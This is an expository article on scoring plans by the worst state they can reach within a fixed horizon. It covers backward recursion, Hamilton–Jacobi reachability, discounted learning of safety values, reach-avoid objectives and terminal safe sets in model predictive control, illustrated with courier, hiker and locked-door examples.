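# Scoring plans by the worst state they can reach within a fixed number of steps

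## What it means to score a plan by its worst reachable state

The worst-state score is a number that rates a plan when the planner cannot predict everything that will happen. To find it, list every situation the plan might lead to within a fixed number of steps, note how good each one is, and take the lowest figure. An agent that follows the maxmin rule then picks the plan whose lowest figure is highest. (Writers who count costs instead of values turn the signs round and call the same idea "minimax".)

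Researchers in three fields arrived at this way of choosing while working on different problems. In statistics, Wald (1945), in *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*, looked for procedures that minimize the largest risk, meaning expected loss. In control theory, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, asked when a controller can guarantee that a system stays inside a prescribed region despite any disturbances within known bounds. In robot planning, LaValle (2020), in *The cost of a feedback plan*, rates a plan by the highest-cost history that could follow from it. The three methods are related but not identical, and the control version is the closest to the score defined here because it checks the state at every step.

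### States, disturbances and plans

A state is a description of the situation at one moment, complete enough for the model's purposes. For a courier it might record where she is and whether the parcel is still dry. At each step the agent takes an action, and the next state depends on the current state, on that action and on a disturbance. "Disturbance" covers everything that affects the next state and that the agent does not choose: chance, other agents, errors in the agent's own model. In symbols,

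s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, d_t),

where s_t, a_t and d_t are the state, action and disturbance at step t, and d_t may be any member of a set D of allowed disturbances.

The set D has no probabilities attached. In *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models*, LaValle (2020) distinguishes a robot that has no idea what nature will do from one that has watched nature long enough to gather statistics. Worst-case reasoning needs only a list of what could happen, so the robot without statistics can use it. The list can include what other people do. In *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, agents do not know one another's plans, and a pessimistic agent compares its own plans by the worst histories that the others' actions could produce.

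A plan is a rule that gives the agent's action at each step. The action may depend on what the agent observes, or the plan may be a fixed sequence, such as "left, left, right". *A plan* (LaValle, 2020) also allows for an agent that cannot measure the state, whose plan must rely on the information the agent has collected so far.

Disturbances can make the same plan, started from the same state, end in different places. The reachable set at step t is the set of all states that some allowed sequence of disturbances could produce at that step while the agent follows its plan. LaValle (2020), in *Nondeterministic forward projections*, gives an example. A robot starts at 0 on a number line and moves 2 units to the right at each step, and a disturbance adds −1, 0 or 1 each time. After one step it may be at 1, 2 or 3. After two steps it may be at any integer from 2 to 6, and after k steps at any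 integer from k to 3k.

Under the same disturbances, a plan that checks the robot's position before each move can do better in the worst case than any fixed sequence of moves. Suppose the same robot should stay near 0, and let the value of a position be minus its distance from 0. Under any fixed sequence of moves of 2 to the left or right, the reachable set after k steps is a run of 2k + 1 consecutive integers, because each disturbance widens it by one at both ends. Some position in that run must lie at least k units from 0, so no fixed sequence can guarantee a value better than −10 after ten steps. Now take the plan "move right from 0 or below, move left from above 0". Its reachable set is {1, 2, 3} after one step and runs from −2 to 2 after two. From the third step on, it always runs from −2 to 3, so the worst value stays at −3.

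### The definition

R_t(plan) is the set of states the plan can reach at step t. For a plan that chooses each action from the current state, LaValle (2020), in *Forward projections under a fixed plan*, builds these sets one step at a time, starting with the initial state alone. Each later set contains every state that can result from taking the plan's action in some state of the previous set, under any allowed disturbance. The same method works for a plan that also uses memory if the state includes what the agent remembers.

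Let v(s) be the state value, a number saying how good it is to be in state s, with higher being better. Let the horizon n be the number of steps ahead that the score looks. Then

S_n(plan) = the minimum of v(s) over all states s in R_1(plan), R_2(plan), …, R_n(plan).

There is a second way to arrive at the same number. Follow each possible path separately, write down the lowest value along it, and take the lowest of those. The results agree because every state in a reachable set lies on at least one path that the plan allows. (With infinitely many states a minimum may not exist, and the greatest lower bound takes its place.)

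A courier stands at a depot with a parcel and has three plans for the next two steps. If she takes the bridge, she passes through a state worth 6 and ends in one worth 10 if the weather is good or 0 if it is bad. If she takes the road, she also passes through a state worth 6, but ends in one worth 7 or 4. If she waits, she stays at the depot, which is worth 5. She cannot see the weather from the depot, so she cannot plan to take the bridge if it is clear and wait otherwise.

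| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2, good weather | Step 2, bad weather | S_2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bridge | 6 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Road | 6 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The highest score is 5, so under the maxmin rule she waits. This calculation doesn't use the chance of bad weather, which an expected-value calculation would need. Minimax regret would use the same table but compare each plan with the best available plan in each kind of weather.

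### Any step, or only the last one

In the courier's table, each plan's worst state occurs at step 2 (for waiting, it occurs at both steps), so a score based only on step 2 would give the same three numbers. The two scores can differ for other plans. If the courier could also ford the river, she would pass through a state worth 1 and then reach one worth 8 in any weather. Fording would rank highest by final state, but its worst-state score would be 1.

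Bertsekas and Rhodes treat these as separate problems. Their "target set" is a region that the state must be in at the final time, and their "target tube" is a series of regions, one for each step from 1 to N, that the state must be in at the corresponding step. For any number c, S_n(plan) is at least c exactly when the plan keeps the state inside a tube whose region at every step from 1 to n is the set of states worth c or more, whatever the allowed disturbances do. If the courier requires at least 4 at every step, the road and the depot meet her requirement and the ford does not. The final-state problem is the special case in which the regions before the last step include every state, so that only the final state is restricted.

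The right version depends on whether a bad state does damage that a later good state cannot undo. Collisions are the standard example of such damage. In *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, Paudel and Borquez (2026) take the minimum of a safety margin along the whole trajectory, so one entry into the failure region marks the trajectory as unsafe even if the system leaves again. The same treatment seems severe for a state that is merely unpleasant to pass through, such as a queue.

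The minimum also differs from a total. LaValle's worst-case cost is the cost of a whole history, which is usually the sum over its steps. If we add up the courier's values in the same way, the worst totals are 6 for the bridge, 10 for the road and 10 for waiting at the depot. The road and waiting now tie because the good first step on the road makes up for the poor second one. This can't happen in S_n, because a good step doesn't raise the minimum.

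The definition starts at step 1, so it leaves out the agent's current state. If the depot were worth 3, waiting would score 3, the road would still score 4, and the courier would leave. If the minimum included the starting state, no plan could score above 3, and taking the road would tie with waiting. The definition also checks the state only at each step, so it can miss a car clipping a wall between two steps that both look safe. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, a tutorial on proofs of safety for controlled systems, that in practice one must also consider what happens between adjacent steps.

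### Whose choices the minimum covers

The minimum is taken over disturbances only, because the plan already fixes the agent's actions. LaValle (2020), in *Graph representations of a plan*, describes planning as a game between a robot and nature, where nature is the only decision maker left once the plan is in place. One can then draw an arrow from each state to every state that could come next under the plan. Following these arrows for n steps gives the reachable sets.

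If the minimum also covered the courier's own choices, the worst outcome from the depot would be taking the bridge in bad weather, which is worth 0. Every plan from the depot would then score 0, so the score could not help her choose between them.

Control engineers often rate positions by assuming the best action and the worst disturbance together. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) defines a car's finite-horizon safety value as the largest margin from the edge of the track that any control can secure against the worst disturbance, counting the present moment. For the courier and her three plans, that formula gives the depot a value of 5, which is the score of her best plan with the current state included. One can compute it by working backward from the last step. The worst-state score instead gives each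 plan its own number. Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction in discussing methods that push a set of states forward under a fixed controller. These methods verify that controller but do not find the largest set of states from which some controller could keep the system safe.

Bertsekas and Rhodes describe nature as an active adversary that picks each disturbance to spoil the controller's aim. The adversary is a way to calculate a guarantee that holds for every allowed disturbance, whether or not nature is hostile. If the plan is already fixed, it doesn't matter whether the adversary chooses all its moves beforehand or reacts as it goes, since both produce the same set of possible paths.

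### Three inputs from the modeller

The arithmetic is simple, but someone must first choose the state values, the allowed disturbances and the horizon. Nearly all of the judgement goes into these choices, and poor ones make the score unreliable.

Only the order of the values affects the choice of plan. If the courier's values were 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1,000 instead of 0, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 10, waiting would still rank first, followed by the road and then the bridge. The modeller therefore needs to rank the states but does not need to say how much better one is than another. Getting the ranking right can still be hard. Sahin and colleagues use the distance from the car's centre of gravity to the nearest track boundary, with no allowance for the size of the car, so a car can have a positive margin while its wheels are over the line. This measure is reasonable for checking whether the centre stays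 on the track but poor if there is a wall at the edge.

The modeller's choice of horizon determines which consequences count. Sahin and colleagues look 12 seconds ahead in steps of 0.05 seconds, so n = 240. If the courier looked only one step ahead, the calculation would exclude both endings of the bridge, and the bridge would score 6.

The set of allowed disturbances is probably the hardest of the three to get right. Enlarging it can lower a plan's score and can never raise it, so forgetting a disturbance always errs on the side of optimism. Take bad weather off the courier's list and the scores become 6 for the bridge, 6 for the road and 5 for waiting. She now leaves the depot, on a guarantee that the first storm will break. (She also has no reason to prefer the bridge's 10 to the road's 7, since the state worth 6 on the way there fixes both scores.)

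Listing every possible outcome can make a planner too cautious. LaValle (2020), in *Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model*, considers a sonar that measures the distance to a wall. Its error is usually small, but it occasionally misses the echo and reports an infinite distance. A sound guarantee must allow for that error, and a planner who allows for it may have to conclude that the sensor is useless. LaValle's other example is a friend who offers either 1 euro in cash or a cheque for 1,000 euros. If the planner admits even a remote possibility that the cheque will bounce, the cheque's worst case is 0 and the cash scores higher. If the planner leaves that possibility out, the cheque scores 999 euros higher. The friend's wealth and good record matter only if they persuade the modeller to leave the bounced cheque off the list.

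The definition of S_n also requires that the agent know its starting state. When it does not, the reachable sets can begin from all the states it might be in, which is how Bertsekas and Rhodes treat an uncertain initial state. Using only a best guess is unsafe. Paudel and Borquez point out that by the time a robot's estimated position reaches the boundary of the region where a collision is unavoidable, the robot may already be inside it. They treat surprising measurements as one more bounded disturbance, and they enlarge the failure region when the estimate is uncertain. This keeps the robot outside the failure region with a chosen probability at each individual moment, which is weaker than a worst-case guarantee. They do not establish the same probability for the whole trajectory, and a 1 per cent risk at each of a hundred moments can add up to a much larger risk of failing at least once.

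## How the score is computed

The definition of S_n scores one plan at a time, but most problems have too many plans to score individually. Even with five states, two actions in each and three steps to go, there are 2^15 = 32,768 rules that pick an action for every state at every step. Working backward from the last step avoids listing them all and gives the highest worst-state score that any plan can achieve, along with a plan that achieves it.

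### The backward recursion

Let V_k(s) be the highest minimum that the agent can guarantee from state s with k steps left, counting s itself. Then

V_0(s) = v(s)

V_k(s) = min{ v(s), max over actions a of min over disturbances d of V_{k−1}(f(s, a, d)) }.

With no steps left, only the current state counts, which gives the first line. With k steps left, suppose the agent takes action a and disturbance d occurs. The agent is then in state f(s, a, d) with k − 1 steps left, and the best minimum it can guarantee from there is V_{k−1}(f(s, a, d)). Because the agent doesn't control d, action a guarantees only the lowest of these values across all possible disturbances. The agent chooses the action for which that lowest value is highest. The current state counts too, so the score is either that value or v(s), whichever is smaller.

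The formula puts v(s) outside the maximum over actions, although every path the agent compares includes v(s). This is harmless because v(s) is the same whatever happens next. Capping every outcome at v(s) can create ties between actions, but it can never rank a worse action above a better one.

Since S_n leaves out the current state, the last stage omits the comparison with v(s). The best score available from s is max_a min_d V_{n−1}(f(s, a, d)), and the best action is the one whose worst successor has the highest V_{n−1}. At the next step the agent makes the same comparison with V_{n−2}, and so on down to V_0.

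Control engineers call this method Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, usually when the states are continuous. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for robots, but numbers the steps forward to a final step K and starts the calculation there.

### An example with five states

A hiker is crossing some hills where each step may bring calm weather or a storm. She chooses her action before she knows which.

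| State | Value | Action | If calm | If stormy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hut | 6 | stay | hut | hut |
| Hut | 6 | climb | ridge | ridge |
| Ridge | 9 | camp | ridge | gully |
| Ridge | 9 | descend | hut | valley |
| Valley | 5 | walk on | marsh | marsh |
| Marsh | 3 | stay | marsh | marsh |
| Gully | 1 | stay | gully | gully |

The recursion fills in the next table from left to right.

| State | V_0 | V_1 | V_2 | V_3 |
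| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hut | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ridge | 9 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Valley | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Marsh | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gully | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With one step left at the ridge, camping could end in the gully, worth 1, and descending could end in the valley, worth 5, so descending is better and V_1 for the ridge is 5. With two steps left, descending is still better, but V_1 for the valley is only 3 because the path from there leads into the marsh. Each pass carries information back one step, so the marsh affects the valley on the first pass and the ridge on the second. The third pass changes nothing, and neither would any later one.

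Suppose the hiker is at the hut. With one step left, she compares the V_0 values, 6 for the hut and 9 for the ridge, and climbs to the ridge. With two steps left, she compares the V_1 values, 6 for the hut and 5 for the ridge, and stays at the hut.

The usual recursion in planning adds values instead of taking their minimum. LaValle (2020), in *Nondeterministic case*, derives a worst-case version for costs. An action's worst-case cost is the maximum, over nature's choices, of this step's cost plus the guaranteed cost from the next state. The cost a planner can guarantee from the current state is the minimum of these worst-case costs over all actions. LaValle takes the first step's cost out of a sum, much as the argument above takes v(s) out of a minimum. Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to earn reward, normally adds values too, but it averages over chance instead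 of taking the worst case.

The two recursions can rank plans in opposite orders. If the hiker climbs and then descends, her worst total over two steps is 9 + 5 = 14, while staying at the hut gives 12. By the lowest state on the way, staying wins by 6 to 5. (Staying for one step and then climbing has the highest total of all, 15, and ties with staying put on the minimum.)

### Plans that respond to observations

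The recursion chooses an action separately in each state, so it searches all plans whose actions can depend on what has happened. These include fixed sequences of actions, so the best plan overall scores at least as high as the best fixed sequence.

A plan that adapts to observations can score well where every plan fixed in advance scores 0. Suppose a courier walks to a fork, a state worth 9, and has two routes onward. By the time she arrives, one route has flooded, and she can see which. The dry route is worth 8 and the flooded one 0. The plans "walk to the fork, then go left" and "walk to the fork, then go right" both score 0, because the route she chose before setting out may be the flooded one. The plan "walk to the fork, then take the dry route" scores 8.

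In the recursion, the flood is the disturbance at step 1, and it leads to either "at the fork, left flooded" or "at the fork, right flooded". In each state, one action leads to 8 and the other to 0, so V_1 = min{9, 8} = 8. The best S_2 is the lower of the two V_1 values, which is also 8.

This answer depends on her being able to tell the two states apart. If fog hides the flood, the recursion above still gives 8, which she cannot achieve. The calculation must instead treat being at the fork without knowing which route is flooded as a single situation containing two possible states, and both actions from it have a worst case of 0. In general, the recursion must run over sets of states that the agent cannot distinguish. N states can form 2^N − 1 non-empty sets, so poor sensors can lower the score and also make the calculation much larger.

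### Who moves first

At each step, the recursion finds the minimum over disturbances for each action, then takes the maximum over actions. This means the agent must choose before it knows the disturbance, and the calculation assumes the worst disturbance for that action. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) uses the same order. Its controller picks an action, and its disturbance policy takes that action as an input.

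If the order is reversed, the agent chooses its action after seeing the disturbance. The value can then only stay the same or rise, because the agent can fit its action to the disturbance. The courier at the fork can guarantee 0 when choosing before the flood and 8 when choosing after it. The number-line robot of the previous section moves 2 units left or right, suffers an error of −1, 0 or 1, and scores higher the closer it is to 0. Starting from 0, it can guarantee a next state worth −3 if it moves before the error is known, or −2 if it sees the error first.

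The order of action and disturbance in the model should therefore match the order in the real system. A gust that arrives while a drone is already turning should be modelled after the action. If the drone measures the wind before turning, the measured wind is part of the state, and only the change since the measurement is a disturbance.

In continuous time there are no separate turns, so the definition must specify what the disturbance can depend on. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard rule, non-anticipation. If two control signals agree up to some moment, the disturbance's responses to them must also agree up to that moment. The disturbance can therefore depend on the controller's past and current actions, but not its future ones. Without that restriction, the worst disturbance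 could depend on the entire future control signal, and the value would drop to the score of the best fixed control signal, which gets no benefit from responding to observations.

The order in which the control and the disturbance are chosen is easy to misread in compact notation. Feng and colleagues count a state as lost if, for every control, some disturbance causes failure. They count a target as safely reachable if, for every disturbance, some control reaches it. If these definitions are read literally, the controller chooses before the disturbance in the first and after it in the second.

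### The cost of the calculation

Each pass examines every combination of state, action and disturbance once. With N states, A actions and D disturbances, n steps take about n × N × A × D evaluations. For a million states, ten actions, ten disturbances and twenty steps, that is two billion evaluations, which an ordinary computer can easily handle. Following every path separately would require checking 100^20 = 10^40 paths from each starting state.

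A longer horizon need not take much more computation. For any number c, the set of states with V_k of at least c can only lose members as k grows, and once a pass leaves the set unchanged, it never changes again. The values on a graph with N states therefore stop changing after at most N passes, whatever the horizon, which matters for guarantees beyond the horizon.

Most physical systems have continuous states, so the usual approach is to lay a grid over them and store a value at each grid point. N, the number of grid points, quickly becomes too large to store as variables are added. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million grid points and six need 10^12, or 4 terabytes at four bytes each. A drone's position, orientation and their rates of change make twelve variables, which would need 10^24 points. In their survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*,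 Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) put the practical limit of grid methods at six dimensions.

Such methods approximate a continuous-time version of the recursion. Ganai and colleagues write it for costs; with values it becomes

0 = min{ v(s) − V(s, t), ∂V/∂t + max over a of min over d of ∇V · f(s, a, d) },

where f now gives the rate at which the state changes and ∇V the slope of V in each state variable. At every point, one of the two terms inside the braces is zero and the other is not negative. If the first is zero, no moment ahead is worse than the present one. If the second is zero, V stays constant as the state moves under the best control and the worst disturbance.

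For discrete problems, a planner can sometimes avoid the growth in N by working on whole sets of states at once instead of on individual states. Jensen and Veloso (2000), in *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains*, do this by storing the sets as decision diagrams, which are compressed flow charts that answer yes or no after checking one true-or-false variable at a time. One could also compute V_k this way, by storing the set of states worth at least c for each value c. The saving depends on how regular the problem is and on the order in which the diagram checks the variables. For one formula that Jensen and Veloso discuss, the diagram grows in proportion to the number of variables under a good order but exponentially under a bad one, and for some other formulas it grows exponentially under every order.

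### Learning the values

For larger continuous systems, researchers train a neural network to estimate V from samples. The network begins with arbitrary guesses. Training picks a state, computes the right-hand side of the recursion from the current guesses about its successors, and moves the network's estimate towards the result. Most of these methods drop the step count and look for a single function that suits an endless horizon:

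V(s) = min{ v(s), max over a of min over d of V(f(s, a, d)) }.

This equation has too many solutions. In the hiker's graph no state is worth less than 1, so setting V = 0 for every state satisfies the equation, because min{v(s), 0} is 0 everywhere. The constant 1 satisfies it too. If a network started from either solution, training would not move it away. The table above avoided this problem because it started from V_0 = v and was computed without errors, but neither condition is guaranteed for a network in training.

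The undiscounted update rule is not a contraction. An update rule is a contraction if applying it to any two sets of guesses multiplies the largest gap between them by at most a fixed factor below 1. The undiscounted rule does not do this, because a set of guesses that are all 0 and a set that are all 1 stay exactly 1 apart after every update. A contraction has exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach it from any starting point.

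Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, repaired the equation with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In the notation used here, and without disturbances, their version is

V(s) = (1 − γ) v(s) + γ min{ v(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

Taking minima and maxima never widens the gap between two sets of guesses, and multiplying by γ shrinks it, so the rule is a contraction. One can read γ as the chance that the episode continues after each step. With probability 1 − γ, it stops and only the current state counts.

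Under that reading, a disaster far ahead counts for less because the imagined episode may stop before it happens. Suppose a car will hit a wall in m steps whatever it does, every state before the crash scores 10, and the crash scores −10. The true V is −10, but the discounted equation gives 10 − 20γ^m. With γ = 0.9, this is already positive seven steps from the wall, so treating a positive value as safe would pass a car that is certain to crash. With γ = 0.99, it is positive from 69 steps out. For this avoidance problem, the exact solution to the discounted equation can only err by overestimating V, because the formula mixes v(s) into a quantity that never exceeds v(s).

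Raising γ towards 1 removes the distortion but weakens the contraction that the discount is meant to provide. In practice, researchers raise γ gradually during training.

Learning has made much larger problems tractable. According to Ganai and colleagues, Fisac's group used the discounted equation on a simulated running robot with 18 state variables, and later work used more than 100. Part of that gain came from solving an easier problem, since five of the seven methods in the survey's table that learn without a model of the system assumed no disturbance. These five take the minimum over the states on one predictable path, so their scores don't guarantee safety if a disturbance pushes the system off that path.

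If a learner averages over random next states, the score becomes an average of worst values rather than a worst value. Ganai and colleagues describe replacing v(s) with a marker for whether s violates a constraint. The recursion then gives the probability of ever violating the constraint, which has a clear meaning.

### What changed in 2026

Several groups have tried to keep the contraction while reducing the distortion. In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) multiply each future value by a discount that shrinks with time, instead of mixing in the present value. The discount is positive, so it cannot change the value's sign. They work out the theory for reaching a target without disturbances, and state that the avoidance case is analogous. In the doomed-car example, the value becomes −10γ^m, which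 is negative at any distance from the wall.

The sign of the discounted value is enough to tell whether a state is safe, but the worst-state score also has to rank plans by how bad their worst states are. With γ = 0.9, a crash worth −10 ten steps away counts as about −3.5, so it ranks above a scrape worth −4 now. On an infinite horizon, every state from which the agent can keep all values positive gets the value 0, however wide its safety margin. Discounting also makes the result depend on where the modeller puts zero, whereas S_n depends only on the order of the values.

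*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes the number of steps that each update looks ahead. The method follows a recorded run for a random number of steps, takes the worst safety reading along the way, and only sometimes includes the network's estimate of what comes after. One parameter, δ, controls how often it uses that estimate, and any δ below 1 makes the update a contraction. Another, λ, sets the average number of steps, and the solution approaches the true value as λ approaches 1. In the discounted equation, γ must be below 1 for stability and close to 1 for accuracy, whereas this method uses δ for stability and λ for accuracy. When λ is below 1, the exact solution can understate the danger but never overstates it.

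They tested the method on a simulated humanoid robot with 37 joints and other degrees of freedom. They measured how often the learned value rated a state as safe when the robot later violated a safety limit. The rate was 0.2 per cent on flat ground and 6 per cent on rough ground, compared with 49 and 60 per cent for the discounted one-step equation. A version of their method that looked only one step ahead did about as badly as the discounted equation, so most of the improvement seems to come from looking further ahead. That fits the hiker's table, where it took two passes for the marsh to affect the ridge's score. The method scores a fixed policy (a plan the robot already has) and includes no worst-case disturbance.

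*Contract2Reach* (2026) achieves stability through a contraction that comes from how it divides the undiscounted continuous-time equation into steps. Because no discount distorts the answer, its solution converges to the original value.

Of these methods, Feng and colleagues' is the closest to the finite-horizon score. A finite horizon needs no contraction because the calculation starts from known values, V_0 = v. Feng and colleagues train networks backward in time, one block of steps at a time, and freeze each finished block to provide starting values for the block before it. To approximate the best action and the worst disturbance, they try each component at its upper and lower limits and compare the network's estimates for the resulting states. This is reasonable because their systems respond linearly to controls and disturbances, so with short time steps the best choices lie at or near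 the limits. They report accurate values on problems with up to 80 state variables, far more than a grid can handle.

Errors in a frozen block pass into every earlier block, so Feng and colleagues correct each block against simulated runs before freezing it. They add an extra penalty where the network rated a state safe but the simulated run led to a failure. But the disturbance in these runs also comes from a trained network, and if that network misses the true worst case, the runs look safer than they should and the correction cannot reveal the mistake. The grid's strong numerical guarantees do not carry over to a trained network, which is trained on only a sample of the states.

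### Reaching a goal

Reaching a goal never raises a plan's score, because the score is a minimum over states. The hiker who stays at the hut scores 6 for any horizon, even if there is a magnificent view one day's walk away. Marking every state except the goal as bad doesn't help, because unless the goal is one step away, every plan is in a bad state at step 1 and all the plans tie.

Reach-avoid values address this with two functions. Let v(s) be positive outside the bad states and zero or negative inside them, and let g(s) be positive only at the goal. The score of a path, as Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, give it in slightly different notation, is

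max over times t of min{ g(s_t), min over times τ up to t of v(s_τ) }.

The value of each possible arrival time t is the smaller of g at t and the lowest v up to t. The score is the largest of these values, and it is positive exactly when the path reaches the goal without entering a bad state first.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v | 6 | 2 | 4 | −1 |
| Lowest v so far | 6 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
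| g | −3 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| Smaller of g and lowest v | −3 | −1 | 2 | −1 |

This path scores 2. It reaches the goal at step 2, and on the way it comes closest to a bad state at step 1. The bad state at step 3 doesn't count because it comes after the path reaches the goal. Sharpless and colleagues propose a stricter score for tasks where the danger continues after arrival, such as flying into an airspace and then not crashing. Their score is the smaller of the highest g and the lowest v over the whole path, which is −1 here.

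With disturbances and a finite horizon, the recursion for the best guaranteed reach-avoid value is

W_0(s) = min{ v(s), g(s) }

W_k(s) = min{ v(s), max{ g(s), max over a of min over d of W_{k−1}(f(s, a, d)) } }.

The only new part is the inner maximum with g(s), which lets the agent stop and count the goal as reached if it is already there. Hirsch and colleagues point out that the original score is not a special case of this one, because pure avoidance has no goal to reach and so needs credit for surviving until the end. They define a broader task that includes both avoidance and reach-avoid as special cases. The agent succeeds if it reaches a target in time or is in an acceptable state at the final time, with no violation before then in either case. An agent that cannot reach the goal safely can then still earn a positive score by avoiding violations and ending in an acceptable state.

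On an infinite horizon, the reach-avoid equation is also not a contraction. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) shows that it can have several solutions, some of which mark the wrong set of states as able to reach the goal. A discount in the style of Fisac's group fixes this. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the discounted equation may miss states from which the goal is safely reachable but never adds a false one. Stopping the imagined episode early used to hide a crash, but here it cuts off the agent's arrival. *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds the discount into the score, so that the sign gives the correct set even against a worst-case disturbance. The 2024 paper also gives a discounted value whose sign is correct for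 every γ between 0 and 1.

Some tasks give reward continuously and have no single goal. For these, Rao and colleagues cap the task value at a separately learned safety value, so reward beyond the cap doesn't count. Their update is a contraction when either the policy or the safety value is held fixed, as appropriate, but they could not show this for the two together. They therefore learn the safety value faster than the task value.

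In automated planning, strong planning means finding a plan that reaches the goal under every possible outcome. It corresponds to a reach-avoid problem in which g is 1 at the goal and −1 elsewhere, and v is 1 in every permitted state. W_k(s) is then 1 exactly when some plan guarantees the goal within k steps. The algorithm that Jensen and Veloso describe reports failure if no strong plan exists. A weaker version, strong cyclic planning, also allows plans that may repeat a loop, on the assumption that every loop eventually ends. For a door that sometimes sticks, "push the door until it opens" is a valid strong cyclic plan, but it fails a strict worst-case calculation because the door might stick every time.

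Jensen and Veloso illustrate their planning language with a robot that must raise a block from height 0 to height 3, one level per step, while a baby hits the robot. Any hit may break the robot permanently, and the first may do so when the block is only at height 1, so no strong plan exists. No strong cyclic plan exists either, because a broken robot can never finish. The worst-state score can still rank plans. If each state's value is the height of the block, a plan that lifts whenever possible scores 1 over three steps, while a plan that lowers the block after the first lift scores 0.

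## What changes with the length of the horizon

Looking one step further ahead can lower a plan's worst-state score or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it. The score over n + 1 steps is the lower of two numbers, the score over n steps and the lowest value the plan could reach at step n + 1:

S_{n+1}(plan) = min{ S_n(plan), the lowest v(s) in R_{n+1}(plan) }.

If a plan stays the same but runs for one more step, its score cannot rise. The new score, S_{n+1}, is the lower of S_n and the value of the worst state the plan can reach at step n+1, so it is at most S_n. Since this holds for every plan, the best available score cannot rise either.

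The choice of plan can still switch from one plan to another and back as the horizon gets longer. Suppose the courier at the depot is a robot, and if it waits, its battery dies at step 3, leaving it in a state worth 1. If it takes the bridge or the road, it reaches the same states as before and stays there at step 3.

| Horizon | Bridge | Road | Wait | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| n = 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 | Bridge or Road |
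| n = 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 | Wait |
| n = 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Road |

If the robot breaks the first tie in favour of the road, it takes the road at n = 1, waits at n = 2 and takes the road again at n = 3. So a planner can't validate a horizon by adding one step and checking that the choice stays the same.

If states take only K different values, the plan with the sole highest score can change at most K − 1 times as the horizon grows, so the reversals must eventually stop. Suppose one plan has the sole highest score at some horizon and another has it at a longer one. The second plan scored lower than the first at the shorter horizon, and its score can't rise as the horizon grows, so the highest score must have fallen in between. With K values, it can fall at most K − 1 times.

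### A door that locks behind the agent

An agent stands in front of a one-way door. Behind it are three rooms worth 6 each, followed by a pit worth 0. Once the agent enters, it cannot stop or turn back before reaching the pit. If it stays outside, it remains in a state worth 5. There are no disturbances.

With a horizon of n = 3, entering the corridor scores 6 and staying out scores 5, so the agent enters. With n = 4, entering scores 0, so the agent stays out. If the corridor were longer, the agent would wrongly enter it even with n = 4, so no single horizon is long enough for every problem. If the model has N states, N + 1 steps are always enough, because the values in the backward recursion stop changing after at most N passes. This bound doesn't apply to continuous systems, which have infinitely many states.

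Most practical planners carry out only the first action of a plan, observe the result and plan again. This doesn't help the agent with n = 3, because replanning can only correct a mistake that a later action can still undo. From the first room, the agent's three steps cover the second room, the third room and the pit, so the search finds the pit one step too late, when every plan scores 0.

Replanning after each step does help an agent with n = 4. The plan "stay out for one step, then go in" passes through states worth 5, 6, 6 and 6, so it ties with staying out for good. An agent that carried out all four steps of that plan would finish in the third room with the pit next. If it replans after each step instead, it finds every time that going in immediately scores 0, so it keeps staying out.

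### Ending every plan in a safe set

In model predictive control, a controller plans over a short window, takes the first action, and plans again. Control engineers usually avoid the trap by requiring every plan to end in a safe set.

The agent has a floor c, the lowest state value it will accept. A set C is safe if every state in it is worth at least c and if, from every state in C, the agent has some action that keeps it in C whatever the disturbance. *Learning-Based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control of Markovian Switching Systems* (2020) gives this invariance condition and shows that a terminal set with the property guarantees a solution at every later step, which engineers call recursive feasibility.

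To prove this, suppose the agent has an n-step plan that keeps every reachable state at c or above and always ends in C.

1. The agent takes the first action, a disturbance occurs, and the agent is in some new state s.
2. The remaining n − 1 steps of the plan still work from s, because every path that continues from s was already one of the plan's possible paths. They stay at c or above and end in C.
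3. From whichever state of C the agent reaches, it has an action that keeps it in C for one more step. Adding that action gives an n-step plan from s that meets both requirements.

The same argument applies at every later step. The agent may find a better plan when it replans, but it can always fall back on this one.

In the trap, if the floor is 5, the state outside the door is a safe set by itself, but the rooms belong to no safe set because they lead to the pit. So a plan to go in fails the requirement even at n = 1, and the agent stays out without looking ahead as far as the pit.

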